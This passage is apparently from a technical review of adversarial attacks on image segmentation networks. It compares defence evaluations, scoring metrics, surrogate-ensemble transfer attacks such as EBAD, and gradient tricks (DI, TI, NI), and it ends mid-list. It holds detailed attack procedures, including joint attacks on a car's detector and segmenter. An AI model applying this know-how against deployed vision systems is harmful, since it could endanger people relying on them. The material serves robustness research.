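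For any network in this comparison, one of the four smallest-perturbation attacks is the strongest on at most 5% of the images. At a fixed budget of 8/255, an evaluator could probably drop all four with very little effect on the results. They are more useful for measuring how small a perturbation can be and still make almost every pixel wrong. When Halmosi and Jelasity measured this, DAG was the most successful attack on DDC-AT.

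### Why PIR-AT counts as robust by one score and fragile by another

The two main re-tests of the PIR-AT networks produced similar results. Croce and colleagues report 71.7% accuracy and 34.6% CmIoU for the tiny network under SEA at 8/255. Halmosi and colleagues report 71.8% and 32.8%, using six attacks that SEA did not include and a different way of resizing the images. The match is partly luck, since resizing can move a score in either direction, but it gives no sign that SEA missed a serious weakness.

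The two papers still reach sharply different conclusions. The first presents PIR-AT as the state of the art in robustness because earlier defences had dropped to zero under the same attack. The second concludes that no published network is significantly robust. Its evidence for PIR-AT is NmIoU, which falls from 74.1% to 13.2% for the tiny network and from 75.1% to 12.9% for the small one.

Halmosi and colleagues attribute the low NmIoU to a size bias, in which the networks are more robust on large objects than on small ones. In one of their examples, the attack erases small birds completely, while a large bird in another image mostly survives. The loss of the small birds barely affects CmIoU. The fully perturbed SegPGD-AT network for PASCAL VOC has a similar distribution of single-image scores to PIR-AT and a similar NmIoU, at 13.3%, but its CmIoU is only 5.9%. By their explanation, PIR-AT's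 higher CmIoU comes mostly from large objects.

The per-attack results in the supplement suggest that vanishing objects are only part of the explanation. The table shows the effect of the weakest of the ten attacks on the tiny PIR-AT network.

| | Pixel accuracy | CmIoU | NmIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 92.75 | 72.09 | 74.07 |
| Weakest attack | 92.37 | 69.07 | 20.02 |
| All ten, lowest per image | 71.84 | 32.79 | 13.20 |

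An attack that changes pixel accuracy by less than half a point accounts for almost 90% of the fall in NmIoU. It leaves 83.7% of foreground pixels correct, compared with 86.4% on clean images. Failing to detect objects cannot produce such a low average. For example, if an image is 74% background with one object class and the network labels everything as background, the IoU is 74% for the background and zero for the object, so the image still scores 37%.

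An image seems to score near 20% only if the network predicts classes that are not in it. For example, if the network segments two classes with an IoU of 90% each but also assigns a few pixels to each of seven absent classes, those seven count as zero and the image scores 1.8/9, or 20%. This assumes that the average leaves out classes absent from both the image and the prediction. The clean scores suggest that it does, since counting absent classes as zero would limit an image with three of the 21 classes to 14%. Alternatively, the clean and attacked scores may follow different conventions. Either way, the drop from 74% to 13% is poor evidence of how many small objects disappear. A direct test would count how many objects of each size survive.

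The fully perturbed SegPGD-AT PSPNet for PASCAL VOC does not show this effect. Its NmIoU falls from 36.1% on clean images to 32.4% under the weakest attack and 13.3% under the ensemble. Its low final score therefore reflects strong attacks, and the two networks have similar final NmIoU for different reasons.

The large share of background pixels in PASCAL VOC also makes the results harder to interpret. Below are the scores that remain under the ten attacks, calculated over all pixels and over the foreground only.

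| Network | Accuracy, all pixels | Accuracy, foreground only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT, all perturbed (PSPNet) | 39.3% | 8.2% |
| SegPGD-AT, all perturbed (PSPNet) | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| PIR-AT (tiny) | 71.8% | 53.0% |
| PIR-AT (small) | 70.6% | 55.5% |

The two PSPNets classify only about 40% of foreground pixels correctly even on clean images. They appear robust on this dataset largely because they label pixels as background. PIR-AT is also weaker on the foreground, but still classifies more than half of it correctly.

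A network that labelled every pixel as background would have 74% accuracy under any attack, beating every PASCAL VOC network in the study. It would probably also beat them all on NmIoU, given the 37% in the example above. Only CmIoU would reveal this failure, and PIR-AT's CmIoU is far ahead of the other PASCAL VOC defences. A single high accuracy or low NmIoU is therefore weak evidence about whether a network is robust.

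Stronger attacks reduce DDC-AT and the other networks trained on mixed batches to nearly zero on every score. The dispute over PIR-AT is almost entirely about how to score it. Both groups could accept that at 8/255 the network still classifies most pixels correctly, but loses more than half of its CmIoU and is far less reliable on individual images than its pixel accuracy suggests.

### The best scores under an ensemble

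The highest ensemble-tested scores in these studies date from 2024, and newer defences may exceed them.

| Dataset | Network and training | Ensemble | Budget | Accuracy / CmIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASCAL VOC | UPerNet with small ConvNeXt, PIR-AT | SEA | 8/255 | 71.0 / 36.4 |
| ADE20K | UPerNet with small ConvNeXt, PIR-AT | SEA | 4/255 | 56.8 / 17.9 |
| ADE20K | Segmenter with small ViT, PIR-AT | SEA | 8/255 | 33.3 / 5.4 |
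| Cityscapes | PSPNet, SegPGD-AT, all perturbed | Ten attacks | 8/255 | 69.8 / 20.3 |

Architecture explains part of PIR-AT's lead. When Croce and colleagues applied PIR-AT to a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the design used for the older defences, the network kept 50.6% accuracy and 11.2% mIoU on PASCAL VOC at 8/255. That mIoU is below the 17.0% that Gu and colleagues reported for SegPGD-AT, but Croce and colleagues used a much stronger test, so comparing the published numbers would probably rank the defences in the wrong order.

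The UPerNet results have changed little under newer attacks such as the combination of Tsallis losses, but ensemble testing has not become routine for new defences. Song and colleagues, for example, tested their EroSeg-trained networks with 20 iterations of PGD, and DDC-AT would probably have looked robust under the same test.

### What an evaluation has to state

PIR-AT trains with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and the other three methods with about 8/255, so PIR-AT faces stronger perturbations in a test at 8/255 than it did in training. Testing at several budgets is better than testing at one, because a network can be robust at one budget and fail at the next. Papers also differ on which perturbations are invisible. Halmosi and Jelasity put the limit of visibility at about 0.015 and called perturbations of 0.03 rather visible. A year later, the larger study described perturbations of 8/255,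 or 0.031, as hardly noticeable.

Robustness results need to be reported with every attack's loss, step rule and number of iterations. Changing only the number of iterations lowered DDC-AT's mIoU under PGD from 28.7% to 14.3%. These details are easily lost. SemSegBench, for example, gives the wrong iteration count for SEA.

**Resizing, cropping and tiling.** Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues attack overlapping tiles of an image separately and average the predictions where the tiles overlap, which improves the segmentation. On clean images, they also average in the prediction for a mirrored copy. Halmosi and colleagues use neither tiles nor mirrored copies, and some of the details they needed to reproduce the earlier scores appeared only in the code. Their main text says that they scale the longer side of PASCAL VOC images to 512 pixels, but their supplement describes scaling the shorter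 side to that length.

Evaluations differ in whether they attack background pixels and whether they count them in the score. Leaving the background out lowers robust accuracy on PASCAL VOC but raises the score on ADE20K, where a normally trained UPerNet has 80.2% clean accuracy without the background class and 75.5% with it. Croce and colleagues include the background because a real attacker has no reason to spare it. In the ten-attack study, the smallest-perturbation attacks ignored background pixels on PASCAL VOC while the others attacked them, which may be one reason the smallest-perturbation attacks so rarely did best there.

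Scores depend on the rules for combining attacks and averaging images. For CmIoU, Halmosi and colleagues keep the result with the lowest mIoU for each image, while SEA uses its greedy search, so the same perturbations can give two different values. For NmIoU, the evaluator also has to state how classes absent from an image are handled, because stray predictions can otherwise dominate the average. Reporting the score of an all-background prediction, which is trivial to compute, would make both metrics easier to interpret.

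The DDC-AT and PIR-AT results come from networks that the original researchers released. The SegPGD-AT results come from copies, so uncertainty about that defence will remain until someone tests the original weights.

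## Attacks computed on several surrogate models at once

In all the re-tests of defended networks, the evaluator had the target's weights. An attacker without them needs an attack computed on surrogate models to transfer to the target, and using several surrogates makes transfer more likely. This approach works well in published tests on undefended segmentation networks, although much of the improvement depends on which surrogates the attacker picks and on feedback from the target.

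### Why several surrogates transfer better than one

A gradient computed on one network reflects both weaknesses common to most networks trained on similar images and weaknesses specific to that network's weights. Only the common ones help against an unseen victim network. Averaging the gradients of several networks keeps the common part and partly cancels the rest.

A simple model shows how far this can go. For one input value, write the gradient of surrogate $i$ as $g_i=c+e_i$, where $c$ is the common part and $e_i$ a deviation with variance $\sigma^2$. If the deviations of any two surrogates have correlation $\rho$, then

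$$\text{Var}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\Big)=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\Big).$$

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack depends on how often the average gradient has the same sign as $c$. If the deviations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation twice the size of $c$, one surrogate gives the right sign for 69% of input values, and six surrogates with independent deviations give it for 89%. With a correlation of 0.5, six surrogates reach only 74%, and adding more cannot raise this above 76%. Real gradients are less regular, but this is roughly why adding similar surrogates soon stops helping. The calculation also assumes that the victim shares $c$, and a network that relies on different features of the image may not.

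Image classification gives a fairly clean test. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a momentum-based attack on one surrogate and on four, with the same budget and number of iterations. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled four transformer-based classifiers on 23% of images on average. With three more convolutional surrogates, the average rose to 54%. On an adversarially trained classifier, the error rate hardly moved, from 40.6% to 43.4%. (Nearly every attack in the review scores about 40% there, so this classifier probably gets many of the images wrong without any attack.)

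Even an attack computed on a large ensemble can fail on an unfamiliar architecture. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) used 20 classifiers as surrogates, 19 convolutional networks and one vision transformer. They tuned a sequence of perturbations on a twenty-first network and tried them in turn on six others. The perturbations fooled the five convolutional victims on almost every image. They fooled the sixth victim, a larger vision transformer, on 18% of images at the first attempt and 63% by the end of the sequence. The researchers also note that their perturbations often fooled every surrogate and still failed on the victim.

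### Combining losses, scores or gradients

An attacker can combine surrogates at several points in the calculation. For one pixel in a targeted attack, let $u_i$ be the logits of surrogate $i$, $p_i$ the probability it gives the target class $y^\star$, and $w_i$ its weight. Three possible objectives, each to be minimised, are

$$-\log\sum_i w_i\,p_i,\qquad \mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_i w_i u_i,\;y^\star\Big),\qquad \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}(u_i,y^\star).$$

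An attack computed on several surrogate models at once can combine the models' probabilities, logits or losses. Yanpei Liu and colleagues proposed averaging probabilities in 2017, and Dong and colleagues proposed averaging logits in 2018.

Averaging the surrogates' probabilities or logits combines them into one model, and an attack can fool that model without fooling every surrogate. If the target class leads by 10 in one surrogate's logits and trails by 4 in another's, it leads by 3 in the average, so the attack appears to have succeeded even though the second surrogate still doesn't predict the target class.

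The choice between averaging probabilities and adding cross-entropy losses also determines which surrogate most influences the next step. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.9 in surrogate A and 0.001 in surrogate B, with equal weights. If the attack averages probabilities, the gradient on A's target logit is 90 times the one on B's, so the step mostly targets A, which is already fooled. If it adds cross-entropy losses, B's gradient is ten times A's, which is much more useful because B is not yet fooled.

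In an untargeted attack the advantage reverses. If 0.9 and 0.001 are now the probabilities of the correct class, B is the network the attack has already fooled. Adding losses gives B ten times as much influence as A, which is the same fault that summed cross-entropy has across pixels. Masked cross-entropy or the Jensen-Shannon loss would probably help too, but the main experiments with surrogate ensembles for segmentation used ordinary cross-entropy.

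When the weights are fixed, adding the surrogates' gradients gives the same result as adding their losses, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The attacker can therefore save memory by loading one surrogate at a time. The results differ only if the attacker rescales each gradient or takes its sign before adding. Taking signs first amounts to a vote on each input value, so a surrogate with large gradients counts no more than any other.

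Little evidence favors one choice over another. Cai and colleagues (2022) found that combining losses did as well as or better than the other two, in a test on 100 images and one victim model. In an earlier competition, Dong and colleagues had found that averaging logits worked best.

The weights can also change during the attack. In *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019) use only the surrogates that the current perturbation does not yet fool. Their method won the targeted track of a classification contest that scored attacks by average perturbation size, with a penalty for failures, so lower scores were better. With two surrogates, the new weighting and a new step-size rule together lowered the score from 41.0 to 39.8. Adding a third surrogate to a later version lowered it from 38.6 to 35.0, about three times the improvement from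 the new weighting and step-size rule. A segmentation version would need a threshold for counting a network as fooled, because a few pixels usually stay correct.

### Matching class lists, resolutions and loss scales

Segmentation makes it easier to choose between averaging scores and averaging losses, because scores often can't be averaged. Averaging probabilities or logits requires every surrogate to have the same classes, in the same order, at the same pixels. Networks for Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC have different class lists, and their output grids may differ in size. Their losses can still be averaged, because each surrogate's loss is a single number computed with its own class list.

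If the surrogates expect different image sizes, the attacker optimises the perturbation at one size and resizes the image inside the attack, so that the gradient passes back through the resizing step. Wu and colleagues found that small differences in how two software libraries performed bilinear resizing lowered their attack's success rate.

The scales of the losses can differ simply because the losses are summed over maps of different sizes. A loss summed over a map of 1024 × 512 pixels has 64 times as many terms as one summed over a map an eighth as wide and an eighth as high. Taking the mean over pixels removes that difference, but not a difference between the losses themselves.

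### EBAD: balancing the surrogates, then searching for weights

EBAD, a 2023 method by Cai and colleagues, minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' training losses. It sets the weights in two stages, and only the second needs access to the victim model.

1. Measure each surrogate's loss on the clean image and set the initial weights so that all the weighted losses are equal.
2. Run PGD on the weighted sum.
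3. Give the perturbed image to the victim, and stop if the attack has succeeded.
4. Take one surrogate, raise its weight by a fixed amount and run PGD, then lower it by the same amount and run PGD again. Try both results on the victim.
5. Keep the weight that gives the lowest victim loss, move to the next surrogate, and repeat until the queries run out.

The initial weight of surrogate $i$ is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_j(f_j(x),y^\star)}{N\,\mathcal{L}_i(f_i(x),y^\star)}.$$

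If two surrogates have losses of 60 and 1, which sum to 61, their weights are $61/(2\times60)\approx0.51$ and $61/(2\times1)=30.5$, so each contributes 30.5 to the weighted loss. Without balancing, the first would contribute 60 of the 61, and PGD could make good progress on the total without affecting the second surrogate.

Dividing a gradient by its loss gives the gradient of the logarithm of the loss, so at the first step a 1% reduction in loss counts equally for every surrogate. The weights then stay fixed for the rest of the PGD run, so this balance can shift. The formula also equalises losses rather than gradients, so a surrogate with a large loss but a near-zero gradient would get a small weight when it needed a large one.

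The ratio of 60 to 1 comes from object detection, where a network draws labelled boxes around objects. Cai and colleagues compared the detectors YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN and found that, for targeted attacks, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times larger. They used these two as surrogates to attack five other detectors on PASCAL VOC images, with a budget of 10/255. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

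| Setting | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Average over five victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights, no queries | 27.9 | 91.5 | 9.8 |
| Weight search with 5 queries | 61.4 | 99.4 | 24.2 |
| Balancing, no queries | 71.1 | 85.7 | 27.9 |
| Balancing and 5 queries | 86.0 | 96.9 | 48.7 |

Balancing needs no extra queries and on average helps slightly more than five queries do. Cai and colleagues say that it matters much less for segmentation, because their surrogates all use cross-entropy and have similar losses. They report no segmentation run without balancing, but the claim is plausible. Losses of 1.2 and 1.0, for example, would give weights of about 0.92 and 1.10, close to the equal weights of plain addition.

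The weight search comes from their earlier method, BASES, which is EBAD without the balancing. Its advantage is that it searches over few values. An ensemble of six surrogates has six weights, whereas a 1024 × 512 Cityscapes image has about 1.6 million colour values. With 20 surrogates, BASES achieved 95.9% targeted success on the classifier VGG-19 with an average of three queries. Two rival methods needed 92 and 101 queries for about 89% success.

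Cai and colleagues also tested how much the small search space helps. Against another classifier, DenseNet-121, equal weights succeeded on 75.5% of images at the first attempt. Running Square Attack, which searches over pixels, on the remaining images raised success to 83.8% with up to 500 queries per image. Searching over weights instead raised it to 99.4%, with an average of 1.8 queries.

### Untargeted results on Cityscapes

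The segmentation experiments use up to six surrogates with ResNet50 backbones, added in a fixed order: FCN, UPerNet, PSANet, GCNet, ANN and EncNet. The victims are PSPNet and DeepLabv3, each with a ResNet50 or a larger ResNet101 backbone, and neither is in the ensemble. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and the table gives the mIoU after the attack, in percent.

| Surrogates | Queries | PSPNet-ResNet50 | PSPNet-ResNet101 | DeepLabv3-ResNet50 | DeepLabv3-ResNet101 |
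| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | – | 77.92 | 78.28 | 79.12 | 77.12 |
| PSPNet-ResNet50 only | 0 | 3.43 (white-box) | 24.18 | 5.05 | 25.74 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.07 | 8.32 | 5.19 | 8.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.33 | 6.26 | 4.32 | 6.33 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.62 | 4.91 | 4.02 | 4.84 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.38 | 2.88 | 1.15 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.79 | 2.04 | 0.73 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

On PSPNet-ResNet101, PGD computed on a single PSPNet-ResNet50 leaves 24.18%, while the attack computed on six surrogates leaves 4.91% without queries and 1.55% with 20. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more surrogates, because the single surrogate is not a member of the ensemble. In the supplement, FCN, the ensemble's first member, leaves only 6.92% on the same victim when used alone. By this measure, replacing PSPNet with FCN accounts for about 17 of the 19 points between 24.18% and 4.91%,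 and adding the other five surrogates accounts for two.

The FCN figure is also hard to interpret, because FCN alone seems to do better than FCN and UPerNet do together without queries. The supplement does not state the number of queries for that table. Its rows for two, four and six surrogates match the 20-query results, but a single surrogate has no weights to search. FCN alone may have been that good, or its attack may have run for longer. Comparing the ensembles of two and six surrogates avoids this uncertainty, and the four extra networks lower mIoU from 8.32% to 4.91%.

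Results on PASCAL VOC also suggest that the choice of surrogate can matter more than the number of surrogates. DeepLabv3-ResNet50 alone left 22.0% on PSPNet-ResNet101, slightly less than the 24.3% left by all six surrogates together without queries. FCN, which did well on Cityscapes, left 38.5% when used alone. Arnab and colleagues had found that perturbations computed on networks with multi-scale processing transfer better. DeepLabv3's result fits that finding, but PSPNet-ResNet50 also combines information at several scales and left 37.1%.

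The shared backbone is a clearer limitation. Cai and colleagues repeated the PASCAL VOC attacks on PSPNet-ResNet101 after giving every surrogate a ResNet101 backbone.

| Surrogates | Queries | mIoU with ResNet50 surrogates | mIoU with ResNet101 surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 38.51 | 24.76 |
| 6 | 0 | 24.28 | 12.49 |
| 6 | 20 | 18.07 | 4.04 |

An attack computed on one surrogate with the victim's backbone works about as well as an attack computed on six surrogates with the other backbone. Networks that share a backbone probably share many of its accidental weaknesses, so six decoders on ResNet50 are less diverse than they appear. An attacker who does not know the victim's backbone would want surrogates with different backbones, but the experiments include no such ensemble. They also include no adversarially trained victim, so the lowest scores in these tables apply only to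 ordinary networks and can't be used to predict how well PIR-AT would resist these attacks.

### Choosing the wrong answer

The attacker's task is harder in the targeted experiments. For each image, the attacker selects the region of the class that covers the most pixels, usually road or building. The attacker then finds the least likely class at each pixel in the region and uses the most frequent of these as the target for the whole region. The score is the share of the region's pixels that the victim assigns to the target class after the attack. Changes outside the region do not affect the score, so the task is more lenient in that respect than that of Fischer and colleagues, who also measured how well their attack preserved the rest of the map.

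| Surrogates | PSPNet-ResNet50, no queries | PSPNet-ResNet50, 20 queries | PSPNet-ResNet101, no queries | PSPNet-ResNet101, 20 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39.15 | – | 10.21 | – |
| 2 | 52.15 | 83.97 | 12.28 | 51.80 |
| 3 | 43.17 | 88.88 | 11.34 | 64.63 |
| 4 | 51.44 | 91.51 | 26.13 | 64.28 |
| 5 | 52.24 | 92.91 | 23.88 | 69.09 |

On PSPNet-ResNet101, attack success rises from 10.21% of pixels with one surrogate to 69.09% with five surrogates and 20 queries. Five surrogates without queries reach only 23.88%, so about three quarters of the gain requires queries to the victim model. Two surrogates with queries do far better than five without. When there are no queries, adding a third surrogate lowers success on both victim models, so extra surrogates do not consistently help.

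Victims are even harder to attack when their backbones differ more from the surrogates'. Against a PSPNet built on MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, an attack computed on five surrogates reached 7.8% without queries and 30.2% with 20. Against an FCN built on ResNeSt, the figures were 3.1% and 34.6%. Targeted attacks on segmentation therefore mostly fail to transfer without queries unless the attacker has a surrogate similar to the victim.

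### One perturbation for a detector and a segmenter

A car may run an object detector and a segmentation network on the same camera image, and an attacker may want both to make the same mistake. Cai and colleagues tested such attacks on 500 Cityscapes images against the detector RetinaNet and the segmentation network PSPNet-ResNet50. Perturbations computed only on surrogate detectors had little effect on the segmentation network, and those computed only on surrogate segmentation networks almost never succeeded against the detector.

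They then combined two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with two segmentation networks, FCN and UPerNet. With a budget of 10/255 and a search over weights, the joint attack had a success rate of 60% to 70% on both victims, close to what the specialised attacks achieved on their own tasks. The rate is the share of images for the detector and the share of pixels for the segmentation network. With a budget of 20/255, both rates passed 80%. In one example, a single perturbed image makes the detector label a car as a traffic light and the segmentation network label the same area as one.

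Adding losses is most useful here, because a detector's boxes and a segmentation map have no common scores to average. Balancing the losses should matter too, since the sum again includes detector losses. However, the segmentation victim was easy to attack because it had the same ResNet50 backbone as both segmentation surrogates. The results for other backbones suggest that the rate would fall considerably against a network with a different backbone.

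### What the queries assume and what they cost

EBAD's search compares candidate weights by the victim's loss. Computing a cross-entropy loss requires the victim's probabilities at every pixel, which few deployed systems would give to outsiders. If a victim returned only its segmentation map, the attacker could still score candidates by counting the pixels labeled with the target class. A count over 524,288 labels gives a graded score, whereas the single label from a classifier shows only whether the attack worked. Searching with this score seems feasible, but the EBAD experiments do not test it.

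With BASES, the attacker can also tune the ensemble weights on a stand-in victim, store the perturbations from each round, and try them on the real victim until one works. This requires only the real victim's final prediction. The tests on the large vision transformer used this procedure and show that it is weak when the stand-in differs too much from the victim.

Some of the gain from queries may come from extra computation. In BASES, each PGD run starts from the best perturbation found so far and adds ten more steps. After 20 queries, the best perturbation may have gone through about a hundred steps, compared with ten for the attack without queries. Cai and colleagues do not say whether EBAD also starts each run from the best perturbation so far. On segmentation, most of EBAD's improvement comes in the first three or four steps of its weight search, before it could have adjusted every weight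 in an ensemble of six, which would be surprising if success depended on finding the right weights. Useful controls would be to run the same number of PGD steps with equal weights, and to try 20 random sets of weights and keep the best, but the paper reports neither.

The attack takes longer with more surrogates and more queries. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, a query for a Cityscapes image takes 2.5 seconds with two surrogates and 5.5 seconds with five. With five surrogates and 20 queries, an image takes almost two minutes and the 500 validation images take about 15 hours. This is fast enough for an evaluation or for preparing a perturbed photograph, but too slow to attack a moving camera, which captures each frame only once.

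### Newer ensemble methods and transformer victims

Most newer work on surrogate ensembles concerns image classification, and much of it tries to improve on plain averaging without feedback from the victim model. Wang and colleagues tested several methods with four convolutional surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their published averages cover 13 models, including the four surrogates. Nearly every method succeeds on the surrogates, so the averages below, in percent, exclude them.

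| Method | Main idea | Four transformers | All nine unseen models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | Equal weights | 54.4 | 52.2 |
| SVRE | Reduces the variation between the surrogates' gradients | 54.2 | 51.4 |
| AdaEA | Adapts the weights and dampens conflicting gradients | 54.1 | 52.6 |
| SMER | Attacks surrogates in random order and learns their weights | 55.3 | 51.7 |
| CWA | Seeks flat regions of the loss that the surrogates share | 39.7 | 43.2 |
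| MBA | Samples many variants of a fine-tuned surrogate | 71.0 | 63.0 |

The review's results barely support its conclusion that methods with adaptive weights or regularised gradients outperform equal weighting. Of the four methods it cites, only AdaEA beats equal weighting across the nine unseen models, and by less than half a point. CWA does much worse, though the shared limit of ten iterations may not suit every method. The only clear improvement comes from MBA, which is not one of the four. It works by creating more varied surrogates, as expected from the model of correlated deviations.

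Adding more surrogates may not be the best use of effort. In the same review, the OPS attack, which applies random transformations and perturbations while computing gradients on ResNet-50 alone, fooled the four transformers on 95% of images. However, OPS may compute many more gradients per iteration, so the attacks may not have used equal amounts of computation.

The EBAD paper offers some indirect evidence on transformers in dense prediction. Of its five victim detectors, DETR, which uses a transformer, was the hardest to fool. With balancing and five queries at 10/255, the attack succeeded on 29% of images for DETR and on 47% to 57% for the others. At 20/255, replacing YOLOv3 in the ensemble with a relative of DETR raised success on DETR from 48% to 56%. But success on RetinaNet, a convolutional detector, also rose by eight points, so the new surrogate may have been better in general.

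The segmentation models attacked in that paper were all convolutional, so its near-zero mIoU scores should not be assumed to hold for transformer-based networks such as Segmenter, where the accidental weaknesses of a ResNet50 backbone would probably help the attack less. Promptable segmenters have no fixed class list and return a mask for whatever object the user points to, so an attacker would have to choose which prompts the perturbation should defeat before defining a loss to add to the sum.

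### Defences that rely on redundant networks

Running several networks and comparing their outputs is an obvious safeguard against the failure of any one of them. *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation* (Bär, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) proposes using a fixed teacher, a fixed student, and a second student that keeps adapting. In *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks With a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution*, Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2020) add a majority vote and a new loss for the adapting student, which continues to learn while the vehicle is driving. On Cityscapes, they report about 50% mIoU under the strongest attacks, instead of 1% to 2%, with clean performance still at about 75.7%.

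They describe the combined system as almost always matching its best non-attacked network, which assumes that at least one network is not attacked. A joint attack is designed to leave none unattacked. Suppose three networks vote on each pixel. If an attack makes each network wrong on 30% of pixels, independently, at least two are wrong on 21.6% of pixels. If the errors always fall on the same pixels, that figure is 30% and voting doesn't help. If each network is wrong on 70% of pixels, independently, at least two are wrong on 78.4%, so the vote can do worse than a single network.

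Two wrong networks win the vote only if they predict the same wrong class, which a targeted joint attack pushes them to do. EBAD's results on its own surrogates show that this can work well when the attacker knows the networks. With a budget of 8/255, one perturbation made each of the five surrogates assign the target class to between 86% and 91% of the region's pixels. The networks had different designs, but they shared a type of backbone and had no adversarial training. The joint attack on RetinaNet and PSPNet is similar evidence against using a detector to check a segmentation network.

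The adapting student is harder to include in such an attack because the attacker's copy of it soon goes out of date. But the attacker can still win a majority vote by fooling the fixed teacher and the fixed student together. A convincing test of this defence would therefore optimise perturbations towards a common target class, against every pair of networks as well as against all three.

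## Combining transfer techniques in one update rule

An attacker with only one surrogate can still improve transfer by changing the gradient step. He and colleagues combine three such changes from image classification in an attack they call an ensemble: random resizing and padding (DI, "diverse inputs"), smoothing of the gradient (TI, "translation-invariant") and Nesterov momentum (NI). All three are meant to reduce overfitting, where a perturbation exploits details of the surrogate that other networks do not share. He and colleagues compare the surrogate to training data and the victim to test data, so methods that help a network generalise should also help a perturbation transfer.

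The evidence of overfitting is clearer for classifiers than for segmentation networks. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), Xie, Zhang and colleagues attacked the classifier Inception-v3 and tested the perturbed images on Inception-v4. Single-step FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 23.5% of images. An iterative version fooled it on only 14.8%, although it almost always fooled Inception-v3. For segmentation on PASCAL VOC, He and colleagues found that PGD transferred better than FGSM from DeepLabv3 to the related DeepLabv3+, but worse to FCN. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) reports that extra iterations can even improve transfer when there is no overfitting.

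### Random resizing and padding (DI)

Write $J(x,y)=\sum_a\mathcal{L}(f(x)_a,y_a)$ for the loss summed over pixels. DI computes the gradient on a randomly transformed copy of the image:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}J(T(x^t;p),y)\big).$$

With probability $p$, the function $T$ resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. Xie and colleagues used $p=0.5$, enlarged 299 × 299 pixel images to a random size below 330, and padded them to 330 × 330. A pattern that works only at one scale and position gives inconsistent gradients under these changes, so the attack relies on it less.

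DI still needs only one gradient per iteration, though the padded image has 22% more pixels at those sizes. A higher $p$ tends to improve transfer but weaken the attack on the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that DI harms transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained, mostly because of the resizing.

### Smoothing the gradient (TI)

TI replaces the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

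$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(W*\nabla_xJ(x^t,y))\big),$$

where $W$ is a Gaussian kernel and $*$ denotes convolution. If three neighbouring values have gradients of 3, −1 and 2, and the kernel weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle one becomes 0.75. PGD would lower that pixel value, while TI raises it along with its neighbours.

The aim is a perturbation that still works when the image moves by a few pixels, so that it depends less on exactly where the surrogate looks for evidence. Averaging the loss over many shifted copies would be expensive. TI assumes instead that the gradient at a shifted image, $G(S_sx)$, is about the same as the gradient at the original, $G(x)$. With weights $w_s$ for the shifts $S_s$,

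$$\sum_s w_s\,S_s^{-1}G(S_sx)\ \approx\ \sum_s w_s\,S_s^{-1}G(x)=W*G(x).$$

This shortcut is hard to justify for segmentation, where the labels have to shift with the image. If the network's output moves exactly with its input, so does the gradient, and $G(S_sx)=S_sG(x)$. Shifting it back gives $G(x)$, so averaging over shifts does no smoothing. Real networks only approximate this behaviour, but it is probably better to think of TI in segmentation as a filter that removes fine detail from the gradient. The convolution takes little computation, but it prevents the attack from using fine patterns, including useful ones.

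### Nesterov momentum (NI)

NI accumulates gradients over iterations and computes each new one slightly ahead of the current image:

$$x^{nes}=x^t+\alpha\mu g^t,\qquad g^{t+1}=\mu g^t+\frac{\nabla J(x^{nes},y)}{\|\nabla J(x^{nes},y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big).$$

Here $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep in each update. Accumulating gradients makes the attack less likely to get stuck in a poor local maximum specific to the surrogate.

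Implemented as written, the look-ahead has almost no effect. An image of 513 × 513 pixels has 789,507 colour values, so dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values leaves entries with an average size of about one millionth. Even after ten iterations with $\mu=1$, the look-ahead moves a typical colour value by only about 0.001% of a normal step. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead would make the look-ahead distance meaningful. In the classification benchmark by Wang and colleagues, NI averaged a success rate of 40.0%, against 38.3% for the same attack with ordinary momentum, so most of its benefit seems to come from momentum.

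The extra computation is negligible, but the perturbation becomes more visible. In He and colleagues' PASCAL VOC tests, the reported image quality corresponds to a root-mean-square change in pixel values of about 2.6 out of 255 for PGD and 5.8 for NI, both under a limit of 8. PGD's steps often reverse and cancel, while momentum keeps NI's steps going in one direction. NI therefore uses more of the allowed change, which may explain part of its advantage. A larger perturbation does not guarantee better transfer, however, since FGSM changes pixel values by about 7.9 and transfers much worse than NI.

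### One iteration of the combined attack

The three techniques fit together because they act at different points in the calculation. One iteration proceeds as follows.

1. Take the current image $x^t$ and the accumulated gradient $g^t$, which is zero at the start.
2. Compute the look-ahead image $x^{nes}=x^t+\alpha\mu g^t$ (NI).
3. With probability $p$, resize and pad this image at random (DI).
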